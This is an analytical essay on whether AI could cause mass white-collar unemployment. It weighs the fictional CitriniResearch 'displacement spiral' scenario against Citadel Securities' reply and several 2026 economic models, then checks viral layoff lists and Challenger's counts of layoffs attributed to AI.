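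These figures show that the economy has repeatedly created new kinds of office work, but not that it will do so again when a machine can learn the new work as quickly as a person. Because they cover nearly eighty years, they also offer little reassurance to someone who needs a job soon.

New work may arrive slowly. In data from the same group of researchers, job titles added during the 1980s accounted for only 3.8 percent of work in 1990. Titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent in 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers. That suggests a long wait between a new technology and the jobs it creates. But an earlier study by Jeffrey Lin, which *AI and the Two Margins of Work* also cites, used different lists of job titles and found that new work instead fell from 8.2 percent of employment in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000. These results differ too much to support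 a precise estimate of the delay.

The two sides disagree about which of these effects is faster. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) expresses this as a condition, *ρ* > *d* × *f*(*g*). Here *ρ* is the rate at which new tasks for people appear, and the right-hand side is the rate at which AI displaces workers, which depends on how fast AI improves. As long as the condition holds, workers' share of national income does not fall. The new tasks could include checking AI's work or working in new kinds of business that AI makes possible. InvestorPlace is in effect predicting that AI will improve too fast for new tasks to keep up. This could be right even though every earlier technology turned out differently, because those technologies improved more slowly and at fewer things.

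Even then, permanent unemployment would not automatically follow. Economists use "comparative advantage" to mean being relatively better at something, given what else one could do with the time. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still employs one, because typing would take time away from surgery. In the same way, people will have work worth doing as long as there is too little computing power for AI to do everything. But that work could pay very little. If AI can do a task for $2, no employer will pay a person much more for it, and many people would rather stop looking for work. So this reply is more convincing about the number of jobs than about wages.

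The article does predict lower earnings for workers as a group, with their share of GDP falling from around 60 percent to between 45 and 50 percent. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and about 60 percent if new tasks fully balance automation. InvestorPlace's figure lies between these, so in that simulation it would require a fair number of new tasks for people. The share can also fall even if almost everyone has a job, because owners of AI companies and data centres can get richer while wages stagnate.

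InvestorPlace compares the result to Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, where a small oil workforce produces much of the country's wealth. InvestorPlace acknowledges that governments there used oil money to create public-sector jobs and pay for subsidies. The comparison therefore suggests a country where many people depend on the state for their income, and where political choices would largely determine how many of them counted as unemployed.

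## What did the Citrini scenario claim, and would its spiral work?

InvestorPlace counted the people who might lose their jobs to AI but mostly left out the effects of their spending less. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) focuses on those effects. In this imagined history, laid-off professionals buy less, the companies that sell to them replace more staff with AI to protect their profits, and unemployment passes 10 percent by mid-2028.

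The scenario's weak point is that the wages a company saves go to AI suppliers, shareholders or customers, who can spend or invest the money. If they spend or invest about 85 percent of it, total demand holds steady. If they spend or invest much less, layoffs could cause a recession, but an endless spiral would also require companies to cut wages by more than they lost in sales.

### A memo from June 2028

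James van Geelen founded CitriniResearch in 2023. In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes CitriniResearch's large following to early tips on AI and weight-loss drugs. Co-author Alap Shah supplied the idea for the scenario, which is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and the last lines return to February 2026 and add that some of it will certainly not happen. A missed date therefore counts less against it than against a forecast, and it is more useful to test whether each step would cause the next.

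The scenario's chain of events starts with cheaper software. By late 2025 a competent programmer with an AI agent could copy the main functions of a mid-priced business program within weeks. Companies that paid $500,000 a year for such a program could threaten to build their own, and one buyer in the story gets a 30 percent discount that way. Software firms lose revenue and cut staff. In October 2026 ServiceNow, a real company that sells software for managing office work, announces a 15 percent cut to its workforce. Its customers have been cutting staff too, and because ServiceNow charges by the user, a customer with 15 percent fewer employees buys 15 percent fewer licences.

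In the scenario, consumers get their own AI agents in early 2027, which compare prices, renegotiate subscriptions and avoid the 2 to 3 percent fee on card payments. This hurts delivery apps, insurers, estate agents and card companies, which all earn money because most people are too busy to shop around.

The scenario's next step is lost spending. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year at Salesforce spends six months looking for work and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. In the scenario, the top 10 percent of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending and the top 20 percent for about 65 percent. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* puts the share of the top 20 percent at 47 to 65 percent, depending on the survey, so the scenario uses the highest estimate. In the scenario, savings let high earners keep up appearances for two or three quarters, which hides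 the problem from official data.

CitriniResearch estimates that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending (roughly, spending on nonessentials) by 3 to 4 percent. That estimate looks too high. In the scenario, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs and do about 75 percent of discretionary spending. If 2 percent of them stopped all such spending, the total would fall by 1.5 percent. The rest of the drop would have to come from workers who kept their jobs but saved more out of fear, which the scenario describes, or from layoffs that fell mainly on the best paid.

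### From layoffs to loans and mortgages

The damage then reaches private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds rather than banks. These funds manage more than $2.5 trillion and lent heavily to software firms, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, took on $5 billion of such debt when two buyout firms acquired it in 2022. In the scenario, AI agents take over customer service, and Zendesk breaks the terms of its loans in September 2027.

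Fund managers reassure everyone that investors cannot pull their money out for years. But much of the money belongs to life insurers that the same managers own, and regulators start requiring those insurers to hold more capital against the loans. The insurers cannot raise the capital or sell assets on good terms, and markets crash in November 2027. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* points out that regulators had worried about heavy borrowing and opaque valuations in private credit before AI became a concern. AI could set off a crisis there, but so could a rise in interest rates.

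The last link in the spiral is the $13 trillion that Americans owe on their homes. The scenario's borrowers have excellent credit and put down 20 percent, but then they lose the salaries their lenders relied on. In 2008, by contrast, many borrowers could never afford their loans. By June 2028 in the scenario, house prices have fallen 11 percent in a year in San Francisco, 9 percent in Seattle and 8 percent in Austin.

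*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* models how such a loss of income affects a typical good borrower, whose income is one and a half times their yearly debt payments. In the model, this borrower has about a 2 percent chance of defaulting in a year. A permanent 20 percent pay cut raises the chance to 18 percent, and a 30 percent cut raises it to 40 percent.

These figures show why lenders would worry about individual borrowers, but a national crisis would also require lasting income losses that hit many borrowers at once, and lenders who were unable to renegotiate. Detroit's house prices fell 40 percent as its car industry shrank in the 2000s, but a local collapse like that need not spread nationwide.

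On the day of the fictional memo, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 index of large American companies is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The mortgage crisis has not yet happened, but the memo predicts that if it does, the total fall in share prices will reach about 57 percent, as it did after 2007. Federal tax revenue is 12 percent below projections because so much of it comes from pay. Congress is still arguing about whether to tax AI computing and give the money to displaced workers.

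The Citrini scenario's unemployment rate is close to the one in InvestorPlace's central case, but smaller layoffs would be enough to produce it, because lost spending and failing loans destroy further jobs.

### The market fall of 23 February

Share prices fell the day after the scenario appeared. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". "Partly" is a sensible qualification, because worries about AI had already led investors to sell shares in several waves over the previous year, first over cheaper Chinese competitors and then over a bubble. After the software crash earlier that month, many were already nervous when the scenario appeared.

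The scenario also gave investors no new facts about any company, since all its headlines from late 2026 onwards were invented. It could still have moved prices by changing how investors read the facts they had, or by making them expect others to sell. One could estimate its effect by comparing the companies it names, such as DoorDash and American Express, with similar companies it leaves out. The fall in the Dow alone doesn't show how much was due to the scenario and how much to everything else investors were thinking about that Monday.

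### Where $30 million of lost wages goes

In CitriniResearch's scenario, companies spend more on AI during a slump even as they cut their total spending, whereas in most recessions companies that lose sales also cut their investment. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI.

| Yearly cost | Before | After | Change |
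| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | $100 million | $70 million | −$30 million |
| AI | $5 million | $20 million | +$15 million |
| Total | $105 million | $90 million | −$15 million |

The scenario makes a persuasive case that falling sales need not stop the company from buying more AI, because the company has quadrupled its AI budget while cutting its total costs by 14 percent.

But of the $30 million that employees no longer receive in this example, $15 million goes to AI suppliers. The other $15 million stays with the company as profit for its owners, or goes to its customers if it lowers its prices.

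How much of this money must return as spending depends on how much the employees used to spend. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* assumes that workers spend 85 cents of each dollar they earn. If so, the employees who lost $30 million in pay will spend $25.5 million less, unless they find other income. To keep total demand from falling, the AI suppliers and the owners must together spend or invest that much of the $30 million they gain. If the suppliers spend all $15 million of their share on chips, electricity, buildings and engineers, the owners must spend or invest $10.5 million of their $15 million, or 70 percent.

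Investing here means paying for something new, such as a factory or a data centre. An owner who buys existing shares only passes the money to whoever sold them.

| Share of the $30 million that AI suppliers and owners spend or invest | Amount | Effect on total demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | $4.5 million | −$21 million |
| 35% | $10.5 million | −$15 million |
| 50% | $15 million | −$10.5 million |
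| 85% | $25.5 million | none |
| 100% | $30 million | +$4.5 million |

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* assumes that owners of capital consume 15 percent of what they receive, although the studies it cites put the figure at 30 to 40 percent. Neither figure includes business investment, which adds to spending. AI suppliers invest enormous sums now and still do in the scenario, where the largest cloud companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. The suppliers' half of the $30 million would probably return to the economy quickly.

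That is less reassuring for American workers than it sounds. Much of the money pays for chips from Taiwan, which supports demand there. Data centres already under construction in early 2026 also can't offset later layoffs, because only additional building adds to demand. And even if total demand holds, particular cities and trades can suffer badly. A turbine maker may thrive on new orders while restaurants near half-empty offices close.

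Laid-off employees usually find other income, which narrows the gap. If all of them did as badly as the product manager who now drives for Uber, they would still earn a quarter of their old pay, or $7.5 million. Their spending would fall by about $19 million, and AI suppliers and owners would need to spend or invest 64 percent of their gains to replace that spending.

### Would the losses feed on themselves?

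CitriniResearch calls this process the displacement spiral and says it has "no natural brake". Suppose the worst row of the table is right and demand falls by $21 million. Other companies then lose sales and lay off staff, who spend less in turn. This continues for ever unless each round is smaller than the one before.

The scenario and *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* both put workers' pay at about 56 percent of American output. So when companies lose a dollar of sales, workers lose about 56 cents and owners about 44 cents. If workers spend 85 percent of their income and owners 15 percent, together they cut their spending by 54 cents. That lowers sales again and leads to a further cut of 29 cents, and the total loss, including the first dollar, approaches $2.18. By this reckoning, the initial fall of $21 million would grow to about $46 million and then stop. Ordinary recessions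 magnify a shock in the same way, but usually by less, because unemployment benefits replace some pay and some of the lost spending would have gone to imports.

The scenario adds that companies losing sales will hurry to replace more of their staff with AI. For each round to be as large as the last, companies would have to shift a further 65 cents of pay to AI suppliers and owners for every dollar of sales they lost. Including the ordinary layoffs, they would be cutting about $1.21 of wages per dollar of lost sales, or $1.30 if owners spent 35 percent of their income. A frightened company might react that strongly for a year or two, but each round would leave fewer wages to cut because a company can replace each employee only once.

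In the scenario, AI becomes better and cheaper every quarter whether or not shoppers cut back, and that alone would cause more layoffs. These layoffs would not be part of a spiral, because lower spending would not make them worse. They might be just as bad for workers, but supporting consumer spending would not stop them.

Central banks and governments could also slow the spiral, though they take time to act. CitriniResearch argues that interest-rate cuts are useless when an AI agent costing $200 a month can do the work of a $180,000 product manager. Lower rates would not bring that job back, but they could persuade other people to buy houses and companies to build factories, which would add the spending the economy lacks. Cook's warning that rate cuts might raise inflation applies to an economy where AI has raised unemployment but spending is strong. In the Citrini scenario, demand is falling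 and prices may fall too, so the Federal Reserve would have more room to cut rates. Congress could also send money to households, as it did in the pandemic, and the scenario depends on Congress arguing for a long time before it does.

### Ghost GDP

CitriniResearch uses the name "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Its example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. The chips replace the workers' output but not their spending in shops and restaurants.

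The machines' owners do get paid, however. Market services such as legal advice or software count toward GDP only when someone buys them, and each purchase is income for the seller. Ghost GDP can therefore only mean income that goes to people who save most of it. If nobody borrows those savings to invest, companies sell less and GDP falls. High growth and missing demand cannot last together for long, and in the scenario the boom of 2026 turns into a recession by the second quarter of 2027.

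*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* defines Ghost GDP more carefully, as the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total pay. If output grows 5 percent and pay grows 1 percent, Ghost GDP is 4 percentage points. Economists can measure this, but it is a new name for a familiar trend, the falling share of income that goes to labour.

In the scenario, labour's share drops from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028. If output stayed the same and people spent at the rates assumed in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, consumer spending would fall by about 13 percent. If owners spent 35 percent of their income instead of 15, it would fall by about 8 percent. Either fall would exceed the 5 percent drop in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Preventing a slump would require investment, exports or government purchases to rise by 5 to 7 percent of GDP. The American economy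 has absorbed a similar decline in labour's share, about a fifth from its 1960 peak, but over six decades rather than four years.

### Citadel Securities' reply

Two days after the scenario appeared, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities wrote the best-known response, a note for investors titled *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Flight (2026) argues that the spiral relies on mistaken assumptions about both how technology spreads and how economies respond to it.

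According to Lichtenberg, Flight accepted that AI might help improve itself but denied that companies would adopt it at the same accelerating pace. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining uses become less profitable. Flight cited survey data showing that the share of people using generative AI at work every day had been "unexpectedly stable". Such a survey would miss a company where a few engineers use AI agents to do the work of many. Still, later evidence supports Flight's view, since employers have attributed few job cuts to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also found that unemployment since 2022 had risen slightly less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed.

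Flight's other jobs figure is weaker evidence against the scenario. Advertised vacancies for software engineers were 11 percent higher in early 2026 than a year before, according to the job site Indeed. But the scenario has these vacancies falling sharply only in November and December 2026, so a rise in February doesn't contradict it.

Flight also argued that computing power would limit the layoffs. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing than companies now use, and the extra demand would push up the price of computing. Companies would stop replacing people on any task where AI cost more than a person. In the scenario's example, $15 million of AI replaces $30 million of wages. If AI prices doubled, replacing the workers would save the company nothing.

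This limit depends on how fast suppliers can add capacity and make models more efficient. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites an estimate by Dave Friedman, a critic of taxes on AI use, that the price of a token has been falling about 200-fold a year. Agents use many more tokens than chatbots, so a company's bill can rise even as the price falls. Scarce chips and electricity could well delay mass replacement by some years, but they seem unlikely to prevent it if prices keep falling anywhere near that fast.

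Flight's central economic argument is that higher productivity lowers costs, which either reduces prices or increases profits. Lower prices leave households with more money for other things, while companies reinvest their profits, pay them out or pay tax on them. If the company in the example passed its $15 million saving on to customers, ordinary households would have $15 million more to spend elsewhere, and they spend a larger share of their money than wealthy shareholders do.

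The benefit would be uneven, because someone who has lost a $180,000 salary gains little from cheaper software and still has the same mortgage payment. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* adds that prices might not fall much if competition is weak, and that AI may save households little on housing, health care and education, which take much of their budget.

Demand falls whenever income moves from workers to AI suppliers and owners who spend or invest a smaller share of it. Flight therefore went too far in claiming that the scenario works only if labour income collapses and owners spend none of their profits. Flight is right that some of the money will be spent or invested, but the dispute is about whether enough of it will be.

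Finally, Flight cited John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour working week. Productivity did rise, but people wanted better and newer things and kept working to pay for them. This is good evidence that people will keep wanting more, but it doesn't show whether companies will need human workers to provide it. InvestorPlace and its critics disagree on the same question about new tasks.

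### Growth without higher wages

One reply to Citadel drew on the Industrial Revolution. Output per person rose in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen called this period the "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who had described it. According to Lichtenberg, the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it with Robert Armstrong, a Financial Times columnist who had leaned towards Citadel's view. Armstrong then wrote that a more nuanced account could support the scenario. Allen told Armstrong that the United States and Britain had been in a similar pause since the early 1970s.

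Analysts at the Bank of America Institute had described something similar in February, without using the term. They found that recent productivity gains had mostly gone to company profits while labour's share of American output fell.

The Engels' pause is good evidence that rising productivity may not benefit workers for a long time, since British workers waited decades. It is much weaker evidence for the spiral. British output kept growing while wages were flat, so the money to buy it must have come from elsewhere, such as factory owners investing their profits, richer households or customers abroad. If AI follows the same pattern, the economy would grow while many workers gained nothing from it. The official figures would look healthy, and shares would not need to fall by 38 percent.

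### Economists' models of the loop

Several papers in 2026 modeled the argument mathematically. Their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about the money companies save on wages.

#### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) cite both Block's announcement and the Citrini scenario, and ask why companies would keep cutting jobs if they could all see where mass layoffs led. They answer that each company keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but shares the lost spending with its competitors.

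If an AI system does the work of a $100,000-a-year employee for $30,000, the company saves $70,000 a year by replacing the employee. In one of the paper's examples, laid-off employees recover 30 percent of their lost income from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the $70,000 they don't recover on the industry's products. The industry loses $35,000 of sales. If it has seven equal companies, the one that made the layoff bears only $5,000 of that loss, so it gains $65,000, while the seven together gain $35,000.

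Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so each company stops when installing AI for the next task would cost more than the company itself would gain. Let *s* be the saving per job, *ℓ* the sales the industry loses per job, *N* the number of companies and *k* the rise in installation cost from the easiest task to the hardest. Companies acting alone automate a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of their work. If they could agree to maximise their joint profit, they would automate only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. If the installation cost rises from zero for the easiest task to $100,000 for the hardest, these shares are 65 percent and 35 percent.

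Yang had argued that companies would have to follow a competitor that cut staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a bleaker result, because in their model cutting staff is profitable whatever competitors do. If all the companies promised to hold back, the promise would not last, since each would gain by breaking it. More competition makes the problem worse, and a monopolist avoids it because the whole loss of sales would be its own. Of the six remedies they test, only a tax on each automated task removes the problem entirely. In the example, the tax would be $30,000 a job, equal to the loss that falls on the other six companies.

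However, their model doesn't produce the displacement spiral. Companies choose only once, so falling sales never cause a second round of layoffs. They also sell as many goods as before at lower prices, so profits fall but production does not.

The basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry and that payments to AI suppliers never return to it. Those assumptions are reasonable for one industry but not for the whole economy, where AI suppliers are also customers. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits, the problem shrinks, and in the example it disappears once owners spend half. With the costs in the Citrini example, where AI costs half as much as the staff it replaces, owners would have to spend 70 percent for the problem to disappear.

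They suggest looking for falling profits in industries with mass layoffs, because cheaper production should normally raise profits. They acknowledge that layoffs had not yet been large enough for this test. Block's higher profits don't count against their argument, since the first company to cut staff gains while its competitors are still paying workers who are also customers.

#### A model with a spiral

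*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* adds the spiral to its model of a race between AI displacement and new tasks. When companies sell less than they expected, they adopt more AI, and labour's share of income falls faster. That share may hold steady, settle at a lower level or collapse, depending on the speed of each process.

In 2,000 simulations with different assumptions, the typical result was benign because new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. About 14 percent of the simulations ended in a crisis, with demand more than 30 percent too low. That share depends on the range of assumptions tested, so it is not the probability of a crisis in the real world.

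The case for a full collapse is weaker than that figure suggests. The paper gives a formula for how fast AI must improve before the spiral becomes explosive. Without new tasks, the limit is *f* × (1 − *βc*)/(*βc*), where *c* is the share of income that workers spend (85 percent), *β* measures how strongly companies respond to lost sales (0.30), and *f* measures how readily AI replaces labour (0.15). These values give a limit of about 44 percent a year, and new tasks raise it slightly. Yet the paper treats its most extreme case as explosive, even though improvement in that case is 40 percent a year, which is below the limit. The equation in the proof, as written, also contradicts the stated result, because it implies that stronger displacement makes the economy more stable.

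The model has another brake that the Citrini scenario lacks. Companies speed up their use of AI only while sales are below what they expected. Once they come to expect lower sales, the pressure to adopt AI faster fades, even if sales never recover.

#### Models with no shortage of demand

Other models rule out a shortage of spending from the start. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the economy always produces as much as it can, and companies invest every dollar that people save, so all of the $30 million would come back and no spiral could start. The problem in this model is that AI profits, which it sets at about an eighth of output, may leave the country. The United States would keep most of them because the main AI developers are American, but a country such as Britain would pay them abroad. Lost wages could therefore be harder to replace in Britain than in the United States,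 where the Citrini scenario is set.

In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) also assumes that prices adjust until everything is sold, and finds that automation can still make households poorer. In the bad case, AI makes existing equipment obsolete, workers slide into lower-skilled jobs, and a small group owns most of the gains. Consumption then falls below what it would have been without automation. With larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and wider ownership, consumption rises. Having AI help workers move up to skilled jobs also raises consumption substantially, even if nothing else changes. Bayraktar's rough reading of American data puts the country near the boundary between the good and bad cases.

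The bad case resembles the Engels' pause more than the Citrini crash. It suggests that governments could keep total spending up and still leave many people worse off.

#### What happens to the people laid off

How much spending disappears also depends on how soon laid-off workers find other jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a job market in which AI systems apply for the same vacancies as people and cost 70 percent as much. In the simulation, AI raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points, even though companies expand from 250 positions to 312.

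In the simulation, about 94 percent of dismissed workers eventually find another job, but unemployment stays higher because AI keeps filling jobs that would otherwise have gone to people. When *Displacement Is Endogenous* simulates a ban on dismissals, AI still leaves five people without work, compared with about 12 when companies can dismiss staff. So around two-fifths of the harm comes through hiring. Layoff counts would not include that share, and neither would the Citrini example, which follows only the wages of people who already had jobs.

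### The scenario's dates so far

In the scenario, 2026 is fairly mild and looks like a boom. Layoffs begin early in the year, profits rise and investors approve. Block fits that description well, and so does the strong American economy of the third quarter. But the cuts that employers attributed to AI by the end of November equal less than 0.1% of the labour force, far too few to damage consumer spending.

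The job market in October is the clearest test of the scenario in 2026. CitriniResearch imagined job openings falling below 5.5 million, 15 percent fewer than a year earlier, with about 1.7 unemployed people for every opening. That would mean about 9.4 million unemployed people, or an unemployment rate of 5.5 percent. The actual rate in November was 4.0 percent, or about 6.8 million people. At that level, openings would have to fall to about 4 million for there to be 1.7 unemployed people per opening.

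Job openings could fall below 5.5 million even while unemployment is low, because employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. That alone would be weak evidence for the scenario, since high interest rates or caution about the economy can also make employers withdraw vacancies. The evidence would be stronger if openings fell sharply in software, finance and consulting but held up in construction and health care, as they do in the scenario by the end of the year.

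The scenario faces harder tests in 2027. It has Mastercard reporting in April that growth in card purchases has slowed to 3.4 percent, partly because people are cutting back on nonessentials. It has the economy in recession by the second quarter and new claims for unemployment benefits reaching 487,000 in the third. An ordinary recession could produce all of these numbers. They would support the displacement spiral only if companies were still increasing their spending on AI and the worst job losses were among well-paid office workers.

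## What do the shared lists of layoffs show?

The lists of layoffs that people shared in the same weeks as the fictional Citrini scenario named real employers, most of which had announced large job cuts. Few of them had said that AI was doing the work. Among the entries checked below, a government cost-cutting drive accounts for about 70 percent of the jobs cut. Only about 1 percent are jobs that, according to their employers, AI had already partly taken over.

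Challenger, Gray & Christmas and Goldman Sachs keep more careful counts, limited to cuts that employers blamed on AI. Challenger's total of 142,393 for the first 11 months of 2026 is less than 1 percent of the jobs Americans normally lose in that time. The true number of jobs lost to AI could be much lower or higher, because some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others shrink without announcing anything.

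### Who posted the lists

Milk Road, a cryptocurrency newsletter, posted its list in response to Dorsey's comments on the layoffs at Block. According to NDTV's *Viral Layoff List Links AI To Mass US Job Cuts*, Milk Road claimed that AI was replacing jobs on a mass scale across the United States. The list included Amazon, Intel, Microsoft, Citigroup, Nissan and UPS, along with more than 300,000 federal jobs cut by DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up in 2025 to reduce spending. NDTV calls the post viral but doesn't give a number of views, so it is hard to tell whether its audience came close to that of Shumer's essay.

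The newsletter Fourth Turning Leader published a longer version of the argument on the day of Block's announcement. Its writer, who runs a finance company and teaches at Arizona State University, listed layoffs at Pinterest (15 percent of staff), Chegg (45 percent), Amazon (about 30,000 office jobs), CrowdStrike, HP, Workday and Salesforce. The writer conceded that some of these companies might be using AI as an excuse, but thought the direction was clear even if half the announcements were overstated.

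The newsletter also reported that DocuSign, which makes software for signing documents online, had just cut its staff from over 10,000 to under 6,000. Those are Block's figures, and the writer most likely attributed them to DocuSign by mistake. The writer took the match as a sign that the two companies had independently reached the same conclusion.

Another widely shared post, from the account Tech Layoff Tracker, claimed in March that Amazon would cut 14,000 more jobs in the second quarter. It said engineers running AI systems were replacing some teams in Amazon's cloud business. Kanchwala (2026), in *Amazon To Reportedly Lay Off 14,000 More Employees In Q2*, noted that Amazon had not confirmed this. The post called Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January "Phase One", although the company had already announced 14,000 cuts in October 2025.

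Some trackers also projected the year's total from its first few weeks. IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026) used a count of 59,121 technology layoffs since January, from the tracker TrueUp, to calculate that the year could end with 265,000. The layoffs Amazon announced in January made up more than a quarter of the 59,121, so the projection assumed that a cut that large would happen every 12 weeks.

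### Checking the entries

The table covers the federal government and five companies from these lists. The federal and Microsoft figures come from the trade news site HR Dive, and the 2025 figures for UPS and Amazon come from Fortune (2025). The January 2026 figures come from a table of layoffs by Allwork.Space (2026), a workplace news site. Angelo reported Salesforce's support cuts, and CXM's *Oracle Leads a Wave of Mass Tech Layoffs Across Q1 2026* (2026) reported the company's later cuts.

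| Employer | Jobs | Date | Status at the time | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal government and its contractors | 286,679 | First half of 2025 | Announced | DOGE's spending cuts |
| UPS | about 34,000 | January to October 2025 | Done | Turnaround plan and changes in what it ships |
| UPS | up to 30,000 | January 2026 | Planned | Fewer low-margin deliveries for Amazon |
| Amazon | about 14,000 | October 2025 | Announced | Lower costs, while spending more on AI |
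| Amazon | about 16,000 | January 2026 | Announced | Part of a plan to cut 30,000 office jobs |
| Citigroup | 20,000, including about 1,000 in January 2026 | By 2026 | Partly done | An earlier plan to shrink the bank |
| Microsoft | about 9,000 worldwide | July 2025 | Announced | Not stated |
| Salesforce | about 4,000 | By September 2025 | Done | AI took over some customer support |
| Salesforce | nearly 1,000 | February 2026 | Done | Not stated |

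These entries add up to about 415,000 jobs, and the federal cuts make up 69 percent of them. Milk Road's figure for the federal cuts is plausible, although NDTV doubted it and wrote that no official source had confirmed it. Challenger attributed 286,679 announced cuts to DOGE in the first half of 2025 alone, plus 11,751 at organisations that had lost federal money, such as charities. But Milk Road was wrong to present the federal cuts as a result of AI, because they came from the administration's decision to spend less on government.

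UPS has the most job cuts of any company in the table, and they span two years. They add up to 64,000, but that total includes 30,000 announced in January, which was the upper limit of a plan that had barely begun. Plans can also turn out too low. UPS forecast about 20,000 cuts for 2025 and had made 34,000 by October. Neither of its reasons for the cuts involved AI. One was that it carries fewer parcels for Amazon and so needs fewer drivers and sorters.

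Citigroup's 20,000 cuts, for example, come from a target the bank set before 2026, and only about 1,000 of them were new in January. A list that puts the full 20,000 next to Block's 4,000 makes it seem as though both happened in the same few weeks.

Amazon's 14,000 cuts in October and 16,000 in January together make up its plan for 30,000, so a list that includes both the rounds and the plan counts the same jobs twice. Fortune puts the first round at close to 4 percent of the workforce, which must mean office staff, because Amazon employs well over a million people. That implies about 350,000 office employees, of whom the second round cut about 4.6 percent. The figure of nearly 10 percent in Allwork.Space's table fits the whole plan better than the second round.

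AI did play a part at Amazon. The company was spending heavily on it in 2025 while cutting costs elsewhere, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said he expected AI to shrink the office workforce in the coming years. But Amazon hoped to save labour later, so its layoffs don't show that AI was already doing the work of 30,000 people.

Salesforce comes closest to what the lists claimed. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI had taken over some customer support and that he needed "less heads" after cutting 4,000 support jobs. Chatbots answer routine questions well, which makes the claim believable. However, Salesforce also sells AI agents to other companies, so Benioff's account also promoted its products. Its February 2026 cuts fit the pattern less well, because they included people in the unit that makes those agents.

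The lists also include Nissan, a Japanese carmaker with most of its employees outside the United States, so its layoffs are poor evidence about American office workers. Chegg, which sells homework help to students, blamed the "new realities of AI" for its cut, with good reason, since students who can use a free chatbot have less need to pay Chegg. But Chegg cut jobs because it lost customers to AI, and a company whose customers are not switching to chatbots would not have that reason to cut jobs.

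Some companies did name AI as their main reason. In January Angi, which connects homeowners with tradespeople, cut about 350 jobs and cited efficiency from AI. Amazon, UPS, Citigroup, Nike, FedEx and the chemicals maker Tronox together announced as many as 48,800 job cuts that month, and Allwork.Space gives other reasons for all of them. The 500 cuts at FedEx were in France, and Tronox was closing a plant in China.

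### How large are these numbers for the United States?

Each month, 1.5 million to 1.8 million American workers lose their jobs, according to the economic forecasting firm Oxford Economics, cited in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At that rate, about as many workers lose their jobs every two hours, counting nights and weekends, as the 4,000 Block laid off.

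The entries in the table mostly cover the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026. At the usual pace, between 21 million and 25 million people would have lost jobs in that time. The 415,000 jobs are at most 2 percent of that. Without the federal cuts, the total is 128,000, or about half a percent, and some of those jobs were in other countries.

This comparison slightly understates the importance of the lists. Much of the normal turnover happens in construction, restaurants and temporary work, where jobs start and end all the time and many people who lose one soon find another like it. Amazon's 30,000 office jobs would make up a larger share of layoffs if only office workers were counted. Still, a list of famous companies can easily mislead readers who don't know how many layoffs are normal. A restaurant that closes and dismisses 20 people never appears on such a list, but thousands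 of small closures add up to far more jobs than Amazon and UPS cut together.

The monthly totals of announced layoffs have a similar problem. Fourth Turning Leader cited 108,000 announced cuts in January 2026, the most for any January since 2009. UPS and Amazon accounted for more than two-fifths of them. In February the total fell to 48,307, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026), even though that month included Block's announcement. The first-quarter total was the lowest since 2022.

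### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

Challenger collects job-cut announcements from company statements and government filings, and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. It has counted AI as a separate reason since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the tally records what employers say and doesn't independently measure why they made each cut.

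The total also depends on when companies announce cuts. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns that Challenger's report doesn't distinguish near-term cuts from later ones. The total can therefore include all the cuts in Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 at once.

The next table shows the job cuts attributed to AI in 2026. The monthly figures are the differences between successive running totals in the reports already named and in International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026).

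| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January and February | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 32% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
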